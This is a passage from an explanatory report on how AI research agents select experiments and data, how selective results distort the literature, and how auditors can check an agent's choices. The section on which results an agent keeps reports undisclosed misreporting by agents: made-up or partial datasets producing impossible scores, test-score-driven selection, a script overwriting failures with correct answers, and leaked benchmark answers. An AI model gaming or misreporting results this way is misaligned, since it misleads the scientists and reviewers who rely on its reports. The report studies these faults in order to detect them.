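The assumption that a target's elements do not mix within its crystal structure influenced both the choice of targets and the judging of results. Each target's calculated structure was used to predict that it would be stable, and also helped to train the software that decided whether the A-Lab had made it. If the elements do mix in the real material, the prediction and the reference pattern are wrong in the same way, and the sample can still look like a success.

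In the hidden band example, the agent never ran the experiment that would have exposed the band. The A-Lab had already collected the evidence it needed, but had not adequately tested the disordered alternative against it. This error was easier to correct because other chemists could test that alternative on the same data without making new samples.

The database was also used to help decide which compounds counted as new, and it could be wrong about that too. Di Gianluca and colleagues came across this problem when they tried to make predicted compounds. The Materials Project labelled one of their targets, YSnCu, "theoretical", although the main catalogue of known crystal structures had an entry for it. They found the original report only in a later, more thorough search. They also describe a generative AI model that proposed a compound whose disordered form chemists had first made in 1971.

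Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds from three databases by melting the elements together in an electric arc. They then compared ordered and disordered structures with the diffraction data.

| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure, new compound | 3 |
| Predicted structure, new composition of a known type | 1 |
| Predicted structure, already reported | 2 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
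| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate compounds | 11 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Disorder was therefore a common reason for predictions to fail, even in a study where people chose every experiment. It was also fairly predictable. An existing model that uses only a compound's composition gave nine of the ten disordered versions more than a 50% chance of disorder, and the three new compounds 20% or less. A check like this relies on different assumptions from the stability calculation, so it could flag a doubtful target before a laboratory spends time on it.

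These results cannot be used to estimate the A-Lab's failure rate, because most of the 34 targets were metallic compounds, whereas the A-Lab made oxides and phosphates by heating powders. Success also varies widely between chemical families. In earlier work that Di Gianluca and colleagues review, one group made 15 of its 16 target compounds, while another made none of its 15.

### Three null results in psychology

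*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a psychology agent that ran an online experiment with 288 people and wrote three papers. The agent did not find what it was looking for, although an agent that judges its own results might be expected to. Several of the researchers work for Explore Science, the company that built the agent.

People gave the agent established methods for measuring visual working memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The agent chose the hypotheses and analyses. Its procedure was to write up each design as a preregistration, a plan that researchers fix before they see the data. Each project took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, plus roughly $4,500 in participant payments.

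None of the three studies found the relationship it was testing. The precision of people's visual memory was unrelated to how well they mentally rotated shapes and almost unrelated to their broader spatial ability. People with more vivid mental imagery were no more influenced than others by what they had seen in earlier trials. The agent reported all three null results, so it did not simply search the data until something supported its hypotheses.

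The three results are not independent, however, because the second and third studies reused the data from the first. Anything unusual about those 288 people could have affected all three results. Preregistration also offers less protection when the data already exist, because an agent may have seen patterns in the data before it writes the plan.

The agent's explanation for the first null result also deserves some caution. It attributed the missing correlation to the "reliability paradox": a task that has a strong effect on nearly everyone may be poor at measuring differences between people. Unreliable measures weaken a correlation according to

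measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation were 0.2 and both tests had a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation would average only 0.1. A study of 288 people would detect a correlation that small about 40% of the time. Low reliability is therefore a plausible explanation, but it also allows the original hypothesis to survive a result that went against it, just as some astronomers still believed in the planet Vulcan after the first searches failed to find it. Testing the same people twice would show how reliable the measures were, but reanalysing the existing answers for a new hypothesis would not.

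### A stray label

An agent's choice of evidence can also go wrong for a trivial reason. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), an article in the trade publication BioPharma Dive, begins with a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule has known side effects on the liver and bile system. The case matches one in *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which tested an agent built from the language model GPT-4o and 29 chemistry tools on questions with known answers.

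The question gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing a chemical structure as a line of text. The agent chose a suitable tool, which predicts side effects, but put the label "SMILES:" in front of the notation. The tool returned an invalid SMILES error. The agent concluded that something was wrong with the structure itself and sent it to a second tool, which converts SMILES to a standard form. It included the same label, and this tool failed too.

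The agent then abandoned the exact structure and asked a general-purpose language model about side effects of a compound with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The model replied with general warnings about toxicity, and the agent incorrectly answered that the molecule did have such side effects.

By then the agent was asking about the wrong chemistry. The notation described two drugs, timolol and brinzolamide, which doctors prescribe together as eye drops for glaucoma. Neither contains an isothiazolone ring. Each step after the first error was reasonable given what the agent believed at the time, but took it further from evidence about these drugs. The attempted check failed because it repeated the original mistake. Removing the label, or trying the tool on a molecule that was certain to work, would have located the problem.

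No patient or drug programme depended on the answer, and the model is now old. The error was also rare. Yu, Baker and colleagues had an expert classify 102 errors from this set of specialised tasks, and more than 99% came from the tools, mostly because the tools' neural networks made wrong predictions. This error was therefore the only one of the 102 that began with the agent's own use of a tool. It clearly illustrates how errors spread, but a company using this agent would have gained more from better prediction tools.

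### Comparing guided and unguided choice

These cases show how an agent's choices can mislead it. A comparison with unguided choice would show how much they help.

The main result from the best-known closed loop in biology lacks a simple comparison of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had reduced the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. People chose the goal and the test protein, and prepared and loaded the materials. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best.

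That result is useful, but a comparison with an earlier recipe cannot separate the effect of GPT-5's choices from the effect of running so many reactions. If only one random mixture in 10,000 were as good as the best one found, 36,000 random attempts would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. The true proportion might be far smaller, in which case the model's choices mattered a great deal. Including some plates of randomly chosen mixtures in each round would have helped to separate the two effects.

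*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* compared an agent with a conventional script in finding the best oxidant for making an organic dye. The agent operated a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the chemicals in a sample and measures their masses. The agent's ranking of the oxidants matched the script's.

The researchers then replayed the archived measurements and let the agent choose which samples to inject. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* reports that the agent reached the highest-yielding condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 injections in random order. That average implies 28 samples, since a random search through *n* samples takes (*n* + 1)/2 attempts on average to find the best one. With eight injections, random choice would find it 29% of the time, whereas the agent found it in every campaign that allowed eight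 or more.

The replay allowed this comparison because the archive also held results for the samples the agent did not choose. However, the replay was easier than live research because the best condition was certain to be among the samples. The test measured only how soon the agent found a top-performing sample, and the agent might have learned little about the rest.

People who use a program to steer a microscope want an accurate picture of the whole sample, not just the best result. In 2023, Saugat Kandel and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory tested a program called FAST on an X-ray microscope. The program measured some points, predicted the rest of the image and sent the beam to the points that it calculated would improve the prediction most. It accurately reproduced the image of a thin film of tungsten diselenide after measuring less than a quarter of the points.

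This works because neighbouring points in an image usually resemble each other. Like the hidden band, a tiny defect in an otherwise uniform area could still lie between the measured points. But a microscope, unlike a collider trigger, can measure the skipped points later, as long as the sample lasts.

Guided choice is also less risky when an instrument directly measures the desired property. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a set of four robotic modules that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while searching for bright ones with pure colours. A wrong theory of why a crystal is bright might slow the search, but it would not make a dim crystal look bright. The A-Lab had to infer what it had made, so a wrong assumption could make a failure look like a success.

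### Why these cases give no error rate

The A-Lab team published one failure rate. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations had a problem, such as a robot arm dropping an object or two devices losing contact. This rate covers failures the software could detect, and it could not count wrong identifications in the same way because they look like normal results.

Such an error is more likely to be noticed when the work receives a lot of attention. The A-Lab's claim appeared in *Nature* and concerned compounds that specialists knew well, and the diffraction data were available for them to check. A similar error in a less prominent laboratory might go unchallenged. Checking is also much easier in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, which Zitnik co-wrote, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often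 verify a solution as soon as it is generated, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A count of known errors would therefore understate the risk in biology.

Companies also tend to announce the projects that worked. The chemistry company Molecule.one says in *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* that GPT-5.4 and its own system, Maria, picked a research area, generated and rated proposals, and ran the experiments that led to an improved reaction. To judge their choices, outsiders would also need to know which proposals the systems rated poorly and whether any of those would have done better. Few laboratories publish the options their agents turned down, and fewer test them.

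The re-examination of the A-Lab's results was careful, but it covered only one kind of error, mistaken claims of success. The correction covers 40 reported successes, four of which were inconclusive. It does not include a similar reassessment of the targets reported as failures, so readers cannot tell from it how many of those the laboratory had made without recognising them, or would have made with one more recipe.

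## How selective data reach the scientific record

The scientific literature contains only results that someone chose to produce and then chose to report. When agents make both choices, they can bias the literature without falsifying anything.

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. The table compares three ways of publishing the results.

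| What the agents publish | Published results | Positive claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Every result, one test each | 1,000 | 80 of 125 (64%) |
| Only positive results, one test each | 125 | 80 of 125 (64%) |
| Only positive results, up to three tests each | 228 | 99 of 228 (44%) |

Leaving out the negative results hides 875 results that a later agent would need to estimate how often ideas of this kind work, though it doesn't make any single positive claim less reliable. Retesting until something succeeds does make the claims less reliable, because each new attempt is another chance of a false positive.

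### Which results an agent keeps

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults. Both are open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data, which was to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

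Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems choose easy benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, knowing only a coded name and the best previous score for each. Agent Laboratory, one of the systems, showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which would happen about once in 4,800 runs if it chose at random. The list was shuffled for each run, so its choices still included a fair mix of difficulties. Real lists usually have a fixed order, so many copies of an agent with this habit could all use the same four datasets.

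The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the previous scores, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it could not see them. This may not have made its own methods look better, since a high previous score is also harder to beat.

To find out whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory trained on test data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. A reader could have seen the unusually good score but not that the agent had chosen its own data.

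The systems also had a chance to report whichever of two equally valid accuracy measures looked better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and replaced both with its own in 16. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering measure.

Both systems used test scores to decide which experiment to report. Researchers are supposed to hold test data back until they have made that choice, because the best of several test scores is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score, and had each system's selection step choose one. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment in training had the worst test score, and ran the selection step again. A selection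 step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Reporting only the best of several scores inflates a result more when the test set is small. Suppose five methods are all 70% accurate and their errors are independent. On average, the best of their scores will be about half a percentage point too high with 10,000 test examples and about five points too high with 100.

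Reviewers who see only the paper are unlikely to notice the four faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them, after planting some of them themselves. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Both systems date from 2025 and were tested on one artificial problem, and newer models may choose better. But part of the fault lies in the design, which shows test scores to the step that picks the winner. Hiding those scores would fix this more reliably than a better model would. In a 2026 study described earlier, the leading agents refused to pick favourable results in one setting but picked them in another, which also suggests that the set-up matters as much as the model.

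### The null-result gap

In *Dead Science Walking*, Kargi Chauhan proposes a measure of how far a literature could mislead an agent that learns from it. The null-result gap is

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate)

Chauhan estimates the gap between the share of hypotheses the literature presents as successful and the share that replicate in three fields. In psychology, a large project repeated 100 studies and about 36% replicated, so the gap is 0.56 if the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. For drug discovery, Chauhan gives a rough estimate of 0.60, based largely on a team that could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies, or 21%. A gap of 0.60 would require the literature to present about 81% of its hypotheses as successful, and Chauhan gives no source for that figure. For cancer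 biology, the estimate is 0.35, based on a later replication project with mixed results.

The last two estimates both come from attempts to repeat cancer research, yet one is nearly twice the other, so such estimates depend heavily on which studies people tried to repeat and what they counted as success. Chauhan presents all three as order-of-magnitude estimates. The fields do not represent science as a whole, because Chauhan chose them for their unusually well-documented replication problems.

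Despite its name, the gap does not count missing null results. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, it is 0.025 if the agents publish everything, 0.36 if they publish only positive results, and 0.56 if they also test each hypothesis up to three times. If their tests were error-free, publishing only positive results would give a gap of zero even though 900 null results were missing. A later agent would still get the impression that nearly every idea works.

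Chauhan also calculates that a research agent could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18, the product of 1.4 for finding papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for judging the resulting ideas. Research on related problems supports the direction of each effect. In one study, language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73% of their summaries. But Chauhan chose the three numbers as cautious round figures rather than measuring them in a working research agent, so the 2.18 is best read as an illustration of how modest biases multiply.

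### Agents that learn from other agents

The distortion could grow if agents' papers become evidence for later agents. Chauhan calls one version of this "ghost evidence", in which several systems draw on the same flawed source and later systems cite the resulting papers as if they were independent.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability should rise to 25%. If five agents each write a paper based on that experiment, and a later agent counts them as five separate experiments, it will calculate a probability of 96%. This can happen even if every paper describes the experiment correctly. The later agent can avoid the mistake only if it can trace all five papers to the same data.

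Some agents already have their own literature. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, an environment in which a reviewer agent assesses papers by other agents. Later agents can read, cite and build on the accepted papers. This saves them from repeating work, but they can also build on mistakes the reviewer missed.

Language models have also been poor at noticing when a source is unreliable. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, none of which mentioned the problem. That was a small model, and a program could check papers against a list of retractions. Unpublished null results are harder to deal with because there is no record to look up.

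Chauhan argues that one agent's claim can reappear in another agent's paper as an apparent replication. This argument is based on how the systems work, not on documented examples.

### Scientific monocultures

A literature can also become biased because too many researchers, human or machine, ask similar questions in similar ways. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) compares this to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole field exposed to the same disease.

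They describe two kinds of monoculture. A monoculture of knowing arises when scientists favour questions that suit their tools. When online studies became popular in social science, for instance, researchers relied more on questionnaires and less on observing behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. AI tools could similarly lead scientists to favour questions with plenty of numerical data. A monoculture of knowers arises when one point of view replaces the many that human scientists bring from their different backgrounds and training. An AI tool may look neutral while reflecting the assumptions of its developers and training data.

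Messeri and Crockett worry most that scientists would not notice the narrowing. Under what they call the "illusion of exploratory breadth", scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. A large volume of new results strengthens the illusion. The agent in the hidden-band example made a similar mistake when it treated its model class as the full set of possibilities, but a scientific community would make it on a much larger scale.

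The argument identifies a risk but does not measure it, and it concerns AI tools in general. Scientists could reduce the risk by using different models or assigning agents to neglected questions, but adding more agents of the same kind would do little. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. All three will miss it 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but up to 30% of the time if they share a blind spot. *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), describes a protein-design competition in which one team found that a separate reviewer agent helped but could not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

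### Narrower topics in 41 million papers

The largest relevant measurement is in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature*. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the 310,957 that used AI.

The study compared topics by converting each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. If follow-up studies don't cite one another, a correction in one may take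 longer to reach the rest.

Researchers have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who used it published about three times as many papers each year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, although Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The abstract describes AI as shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Less than 1% of the papers used AI, so they could have covered a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole.

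The study also provides little evidence about research agents specifically. Most of the period it covers predates them, and the most common AI methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which people apply to data they already have. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the period since 2023 as preliminary. They found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. An agent that runs its own experiments could avoid this cause of narrowing by producing data where there are none, but it might instead concentrate on whatever is cheap to test.

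### A community of 936 agents

A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, released as a preprint in November 2026, gives more direct evidence about agents. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms, and wrote 936 studies with code and data. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so agents could check one another's results by running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint in detail.

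Only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported support for the main hypothesis, far fewer than Chauhan's argument might suggest. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Selective reporting therefore depends partly on what a community rewards. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. This is encouraging, but we can't tell what share of their errors they caught without knowing how many remained.

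The agents often misread their null results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported one, they treated it as proof that there was no effect. If half of all hypotheses are true, and a test detects a real effect half the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, about a third of its null results will miss a real effect. Even a literature full of null results can therefore mislead later agents, which might trust these abstracts and abandon good ideas, much as researchers once abandoned the bacterial explanation of ulcers.

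The agents checked each other's work better when they ran code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They could recognise a kind of problem but could not tell whether the agent had fixed it. An agent editor then turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. The results overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

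In other audits, agents recalculated main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms that the numbers were copied correctly but doesn't establish that the experiments were sound. In one submission, the script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer, so recalculating from its output would have confirmed a false result. The agent editor found the problem by reading the code. After the editor warned the others, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

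Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The finding about rigour comes from a comparison with 202 human preprints, in which the agents scored about two points higher on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, and papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges were two Gemini models that read only the text, although the same study had found text-only referees unreliable. All 21 text-only set-ups it tested failed a simple check with scrambled words.

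The gap in novelty between agent and human research also depends on the comparison. The agents' work scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty than the 202 preprints. The gap was much larger in continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In that field, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Only 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which tend to select for new methods that work, and the agent studies had not been filtered this way, so the true difference is probably smaller than these percentages suggest.

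About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. The simulated scientists did the same when they copied apparent success. However, the agents did not build long lines of work on one another's papers, and citation chains were no longer than chance would predict. The study therefore offers little evidence about what happens when an early error passes through many generations.

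### More papers than moderators can handle

Scientific archives are already receiving far more papers. The preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) attributes part of the increase to AI tools and announces a stopgap limit on submissions from 1 October 2026. Each person may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once.

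These figures show that moderators have too much to check, but they don't measure bias in the papers. They contain no information about how anyone chose the data, and they count papers by people who used AI to improve their English together with papers that an agent mostly wrote.

The arXiv limit of two submissions a month could itself introduce a bias. A researcher whose agents finish ten studies a month can submit only two of them, and may well leave out the null results. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, points out that rejected papers count towards it and that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have.

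## How outsiders could audit an agent's choice of data

Moderators and reviewers who see only a finished paper cannot tell which experiments an agent passed over. Auditors have to recover the agent's choices and check whether different ones would have changed the conclusion.

Suppose an agent reports that a new coating makes batteries last longer at any temperature from −20 to 45 °C and at any charging speed the laboratory can produce. The agent tested 40 combinations of temperature and speed, using one coated and one uncoated battery each time. But the coating shortens battery life when the temperature is in the coldest fifth of its range and the charging speed is in the fastest quarter. These conditions make up 5% of the design space, and the agent never tested them because its early results were most promising at room temperature.

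Six kinds of check could help an outsider audit an agent's choice of data. A selection log, a registered plan and blind analysis have to be in place before the experiments start. An auditor can add a random check sample, adversarial experiments or a replication later, if someone will pay for them.

### The selection log

A selection log is useful only if someone else can reconstruct each choice from it and, if necessary, reweight the results. It needs to contain:

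- every option the agent considered, with its settings
- the option it chose, and the probability of choosing it
- the results it had at that moment
- the model version, instructions and random seed behind the choice
- the outcome, added later, including failed and discarded experiments
- every decision to repeat, drop or stop a line of work

In the battery example, an auditor could plot the 40 logged conditions and notice the empty corner within minutes. They could also find in the log any disappointing results that the agent left out of its paper. The auditor can check the log against something the agent does not control. If the log accounts for 80 batteries but the laboratory used 110, the other 30 need an explanation.

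The probability of the agent choosing each experiment is the hardest part to record. Reweighting fails if the agent always picks the top-scoring experiment. A language model usually has some chance of choosing differently, but its output does not include that probability. An auditor could rerun the same choice 100 times and count how often each option comes up, but an option that never came up might still have a probability of almost 3%, or of zero.

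An ordinary program, rather than the agent, could make the final choice of condition. If the laboratory allows 200 conditions, the program could accept the agent's choice with 90% probability and otherwise pick one of the 200 at random. Every condition would then have at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being picked in each round. Because these chances are so low, a reweighted estimate would still be very imprecise after 40 rounds. The log would take little storage, but the random picks would use up a tenth of the experiments.

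An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out, so a separate program should write it. That program can send an outsider a hash of each entry, which is a short code computed from the entry's text. If the entry still matches its hash later, nobody has edited it since the hash was made, but it may have been incomplete from the start.

Both older and current research systems have kept similar logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the robot scientists Adam and Eve recorded their hypotheses, and where these came from, in machine-readable form. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) presents Just Furnish Context (JFC), a system that uses Claude Opus 4.8 agents to carry out whole analyses of archived collider data. JFC keeps a log of timestamped decisions and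 explanations of failures, which agents can add to but not rewrite.

Later agents also use JFC's log to avoid approaches that have already failed. This saves effort, but it makes them less likely to retry an approach that failed through bad luck, so a log that also serves as the agents' memory can spread the kind of error it should help expose.

### Registering the plan

A public preregistration can expose an agent that changes its hypothesis to fit its results, or that keeps going until the results look good.

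*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates how much an investigator can adjust without preregistration. Vaccaro simulated tests of whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to shift their answers towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to no effect to the opposite effect. A researcher could even pick three models that happened to agree and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

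Vaccaro proposes a template for people who experiment on AI agents. It would require them to disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions of a prompt they tried before settling on the registered one. This requirement would also suit agents that do research.

An agent that adapts to its results cannot list its experiments in advance, but it can register the rule it will use to choose them, along with its stopping rule, its target distribution and the results that would make it give up the claim. An auditor can then compare the rule with the log. The psychology agent mentioned earlier wrote its own preregistrations.

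*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central, machine-readable repository for hypotheses from AI systems. An agent would have to register each hypothesis there before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. Human researchers often resist preregistration because of the extra work, but an agent's software could file each entry automatically, so any omission would be deliberate. The repository would also preserve failed ideas, which developers could use to train later systems.

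If an agent tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. A reader who can see the other 19 entries will know to discount that success. But if registration is free, an agent could file thousands of hypotheses and later cite the few that seemed to come true. To prevent this, the repository would need to require an outcome for every entry and group the entries by agent. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that agreement and compliance would be difficult to achieve.

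Registration has long been standard for clinical trials, but papers can still depart from their registered plans when few people compare the two. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their plans and found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. Software could do much of the work of comparing agents' plans with their papers, provided the plans are specific enough.

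Registration would not have fixed the battery claim, because the agent could have registered its rule, followed it exactly and still never tested cold and fast conditions together.

### A random check sample

An outsider who doesn't know where that part of the design space is can search for it by drawing conditions at random from the whole space after the agent has committed to its conclusion. The agent predicts the result for each condition, and the laboratory then runs the tests.

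Each random test has a 95% chance of missing a region that covers 5% of the design space. The chance that 59 tests all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. Smaller regions require many more tests.

| Share of the design space where the claim is false | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers do not depend on how many settings an experiment has, but an effect that needs a particular combination of many settings occupies very little of the space. If an effect occurs only when eight settings are all in the upper half of their ranges, it covers 1/256 of the space, and the auditor needs 766 tests.

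Noise can hide a problem even when a test lands in the affected region. If this happens in half of such tests, the auditor needs 119 tests instead of 59 to find a 5% region. Noise can also cause false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 59 tests will produce about three, so the laboratory should repeat any surprising result before anyone rejects the claim.

The auditor then compares the agent's prediction error on the random tests with its error on the experiments it chose. The comparison is fair only if the agent made both sets of predictions before seeing the results, because a model usually fits data it has learned from better than new data. The selection log can supply the predictions for the chosen experiments.

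Suppose the agent's predictions of the coating's benefit are typically off by 3 percentage points, but by 40 in the cold, fast corner. On its own experiments, the root mean square error is 3. On the random sample it is expected to be about

√(0.95 × 3² + 0.05 × 40²) = 9.4

The median error would still be about 3, so an auditor who looked only at the median would miss the problem. Auditors should examine the largest errors one by one.

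Equal errors on the two samples can be misleading. An agent that seeks out noisy or difficult experiments will have a large error on its own data, so the comparison could miss an equally large error elsewhere. The auditor should also check whether the random results fall within the agent's stated error bars as often as those bars imply.

The agent must not train on the sample until the auditor has scored it. Mixing in 10% random choices was not enough to correct the guided agents in the earlier simulations.

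In the battery example, the check would more than double the number of experiments. An auditor can save money by sampling according to how people will use the batteries. If only 0.5% of charging is fast charging in the cold, errors there will affect few users, but finding them will take 598 tests. Missing such an error may be acceptable if it shortens battery life, but not if it causes a fire.

Random tests cannot reveal the effect of a variable that the design space leaves out. If every battery in the laboratory came from one supplier, and the coating fails on batteries from another, testing at a thousand random temperatures and speeds would not expose the problem.

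### Experiments designed by an adversary

Random tests don't use what people know about batteries. An engineer would know that lithium metal can build up inside a battery that charges quickly in the cold, and might therefore test those conditions first. That one experiment could reveal a problem that might otherwise take 59 random ones to find.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that this kind of attack should become routine, and that researchers who use agents to analyse data should publish each claim with their best attempts to refute it. Publishers would require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent attack it. Serious attempts at refutation used to take too much time, but agents can quickly attack analyses as well as produce them.

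To illustrate the danger, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find none. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first agent found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found no significant link.

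The two results conflict less than they appear to. Fa and Culjak report the second one per nanomole. Per 10 nanomoles, the estimate is an increase of 0.005 points, with an interval from a decrease of 0.050 to an increase of 0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate. The analysis the second agent found was too imprecise to rule the effect in or out.

An adversary can appear to refute a claim by running a test too weak to detect the effect. Before it sees the result, it should have to show that its test would probably detect the effect if the effect were real. False refutations also need a limit. An adversary that makes 20 independent attempts on a true claim, each with a 5% chance of a false refutation, has a 64% chance of at least one. Requiring significance at the 0.25% level for each attempt reduces the total risk to about 5%.

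Popper, the falsifying agent mentioned earlier, controls false alarms across a sequence of tests. Fa and Culjak report that it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in much less time. But its developers tried it only on existing databases, and according to Fa and Culjak, nobody has yet deployed it with physical experiments. An adversary limited to existing data can reanalyse the battery agent's 40 results but cannot run a test in the empty corner.

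Auditors can also plant results. JFC adds simulated signals of known size to its data and checks that the analysis recovers them. A laboratory could secretly include a few batteries with a known defect to see whether the agent reports the strange results or discards them as failed experiments. This tests how the agent filters its data, which random and adversarial experiments don't test directly.

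### Replication with fresh choices

If another laboratory repeated the 40 battery tests, it would probably get the same results. This would help to rule out a faulty instrument or invented data, but the new tests would leave out the same conditions as the originals. A replication can expose a bad choice of data only if the new team starts from the research question and chooses its own test conditions. If the team also buys its own batteries, it may discover that the results depend on the supplier.

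The value of a replication depends on how independent it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 of the agents' 125 positive claims were true. An independent team with the same error rates would confirm about 64 true claims and two false ones, so 97% of the confirmed claims would be true. If half of the false claims came from a flaw that the second team shared, that team would confirm about 24 false claims, and only 73% of the confirmed claims would be true.

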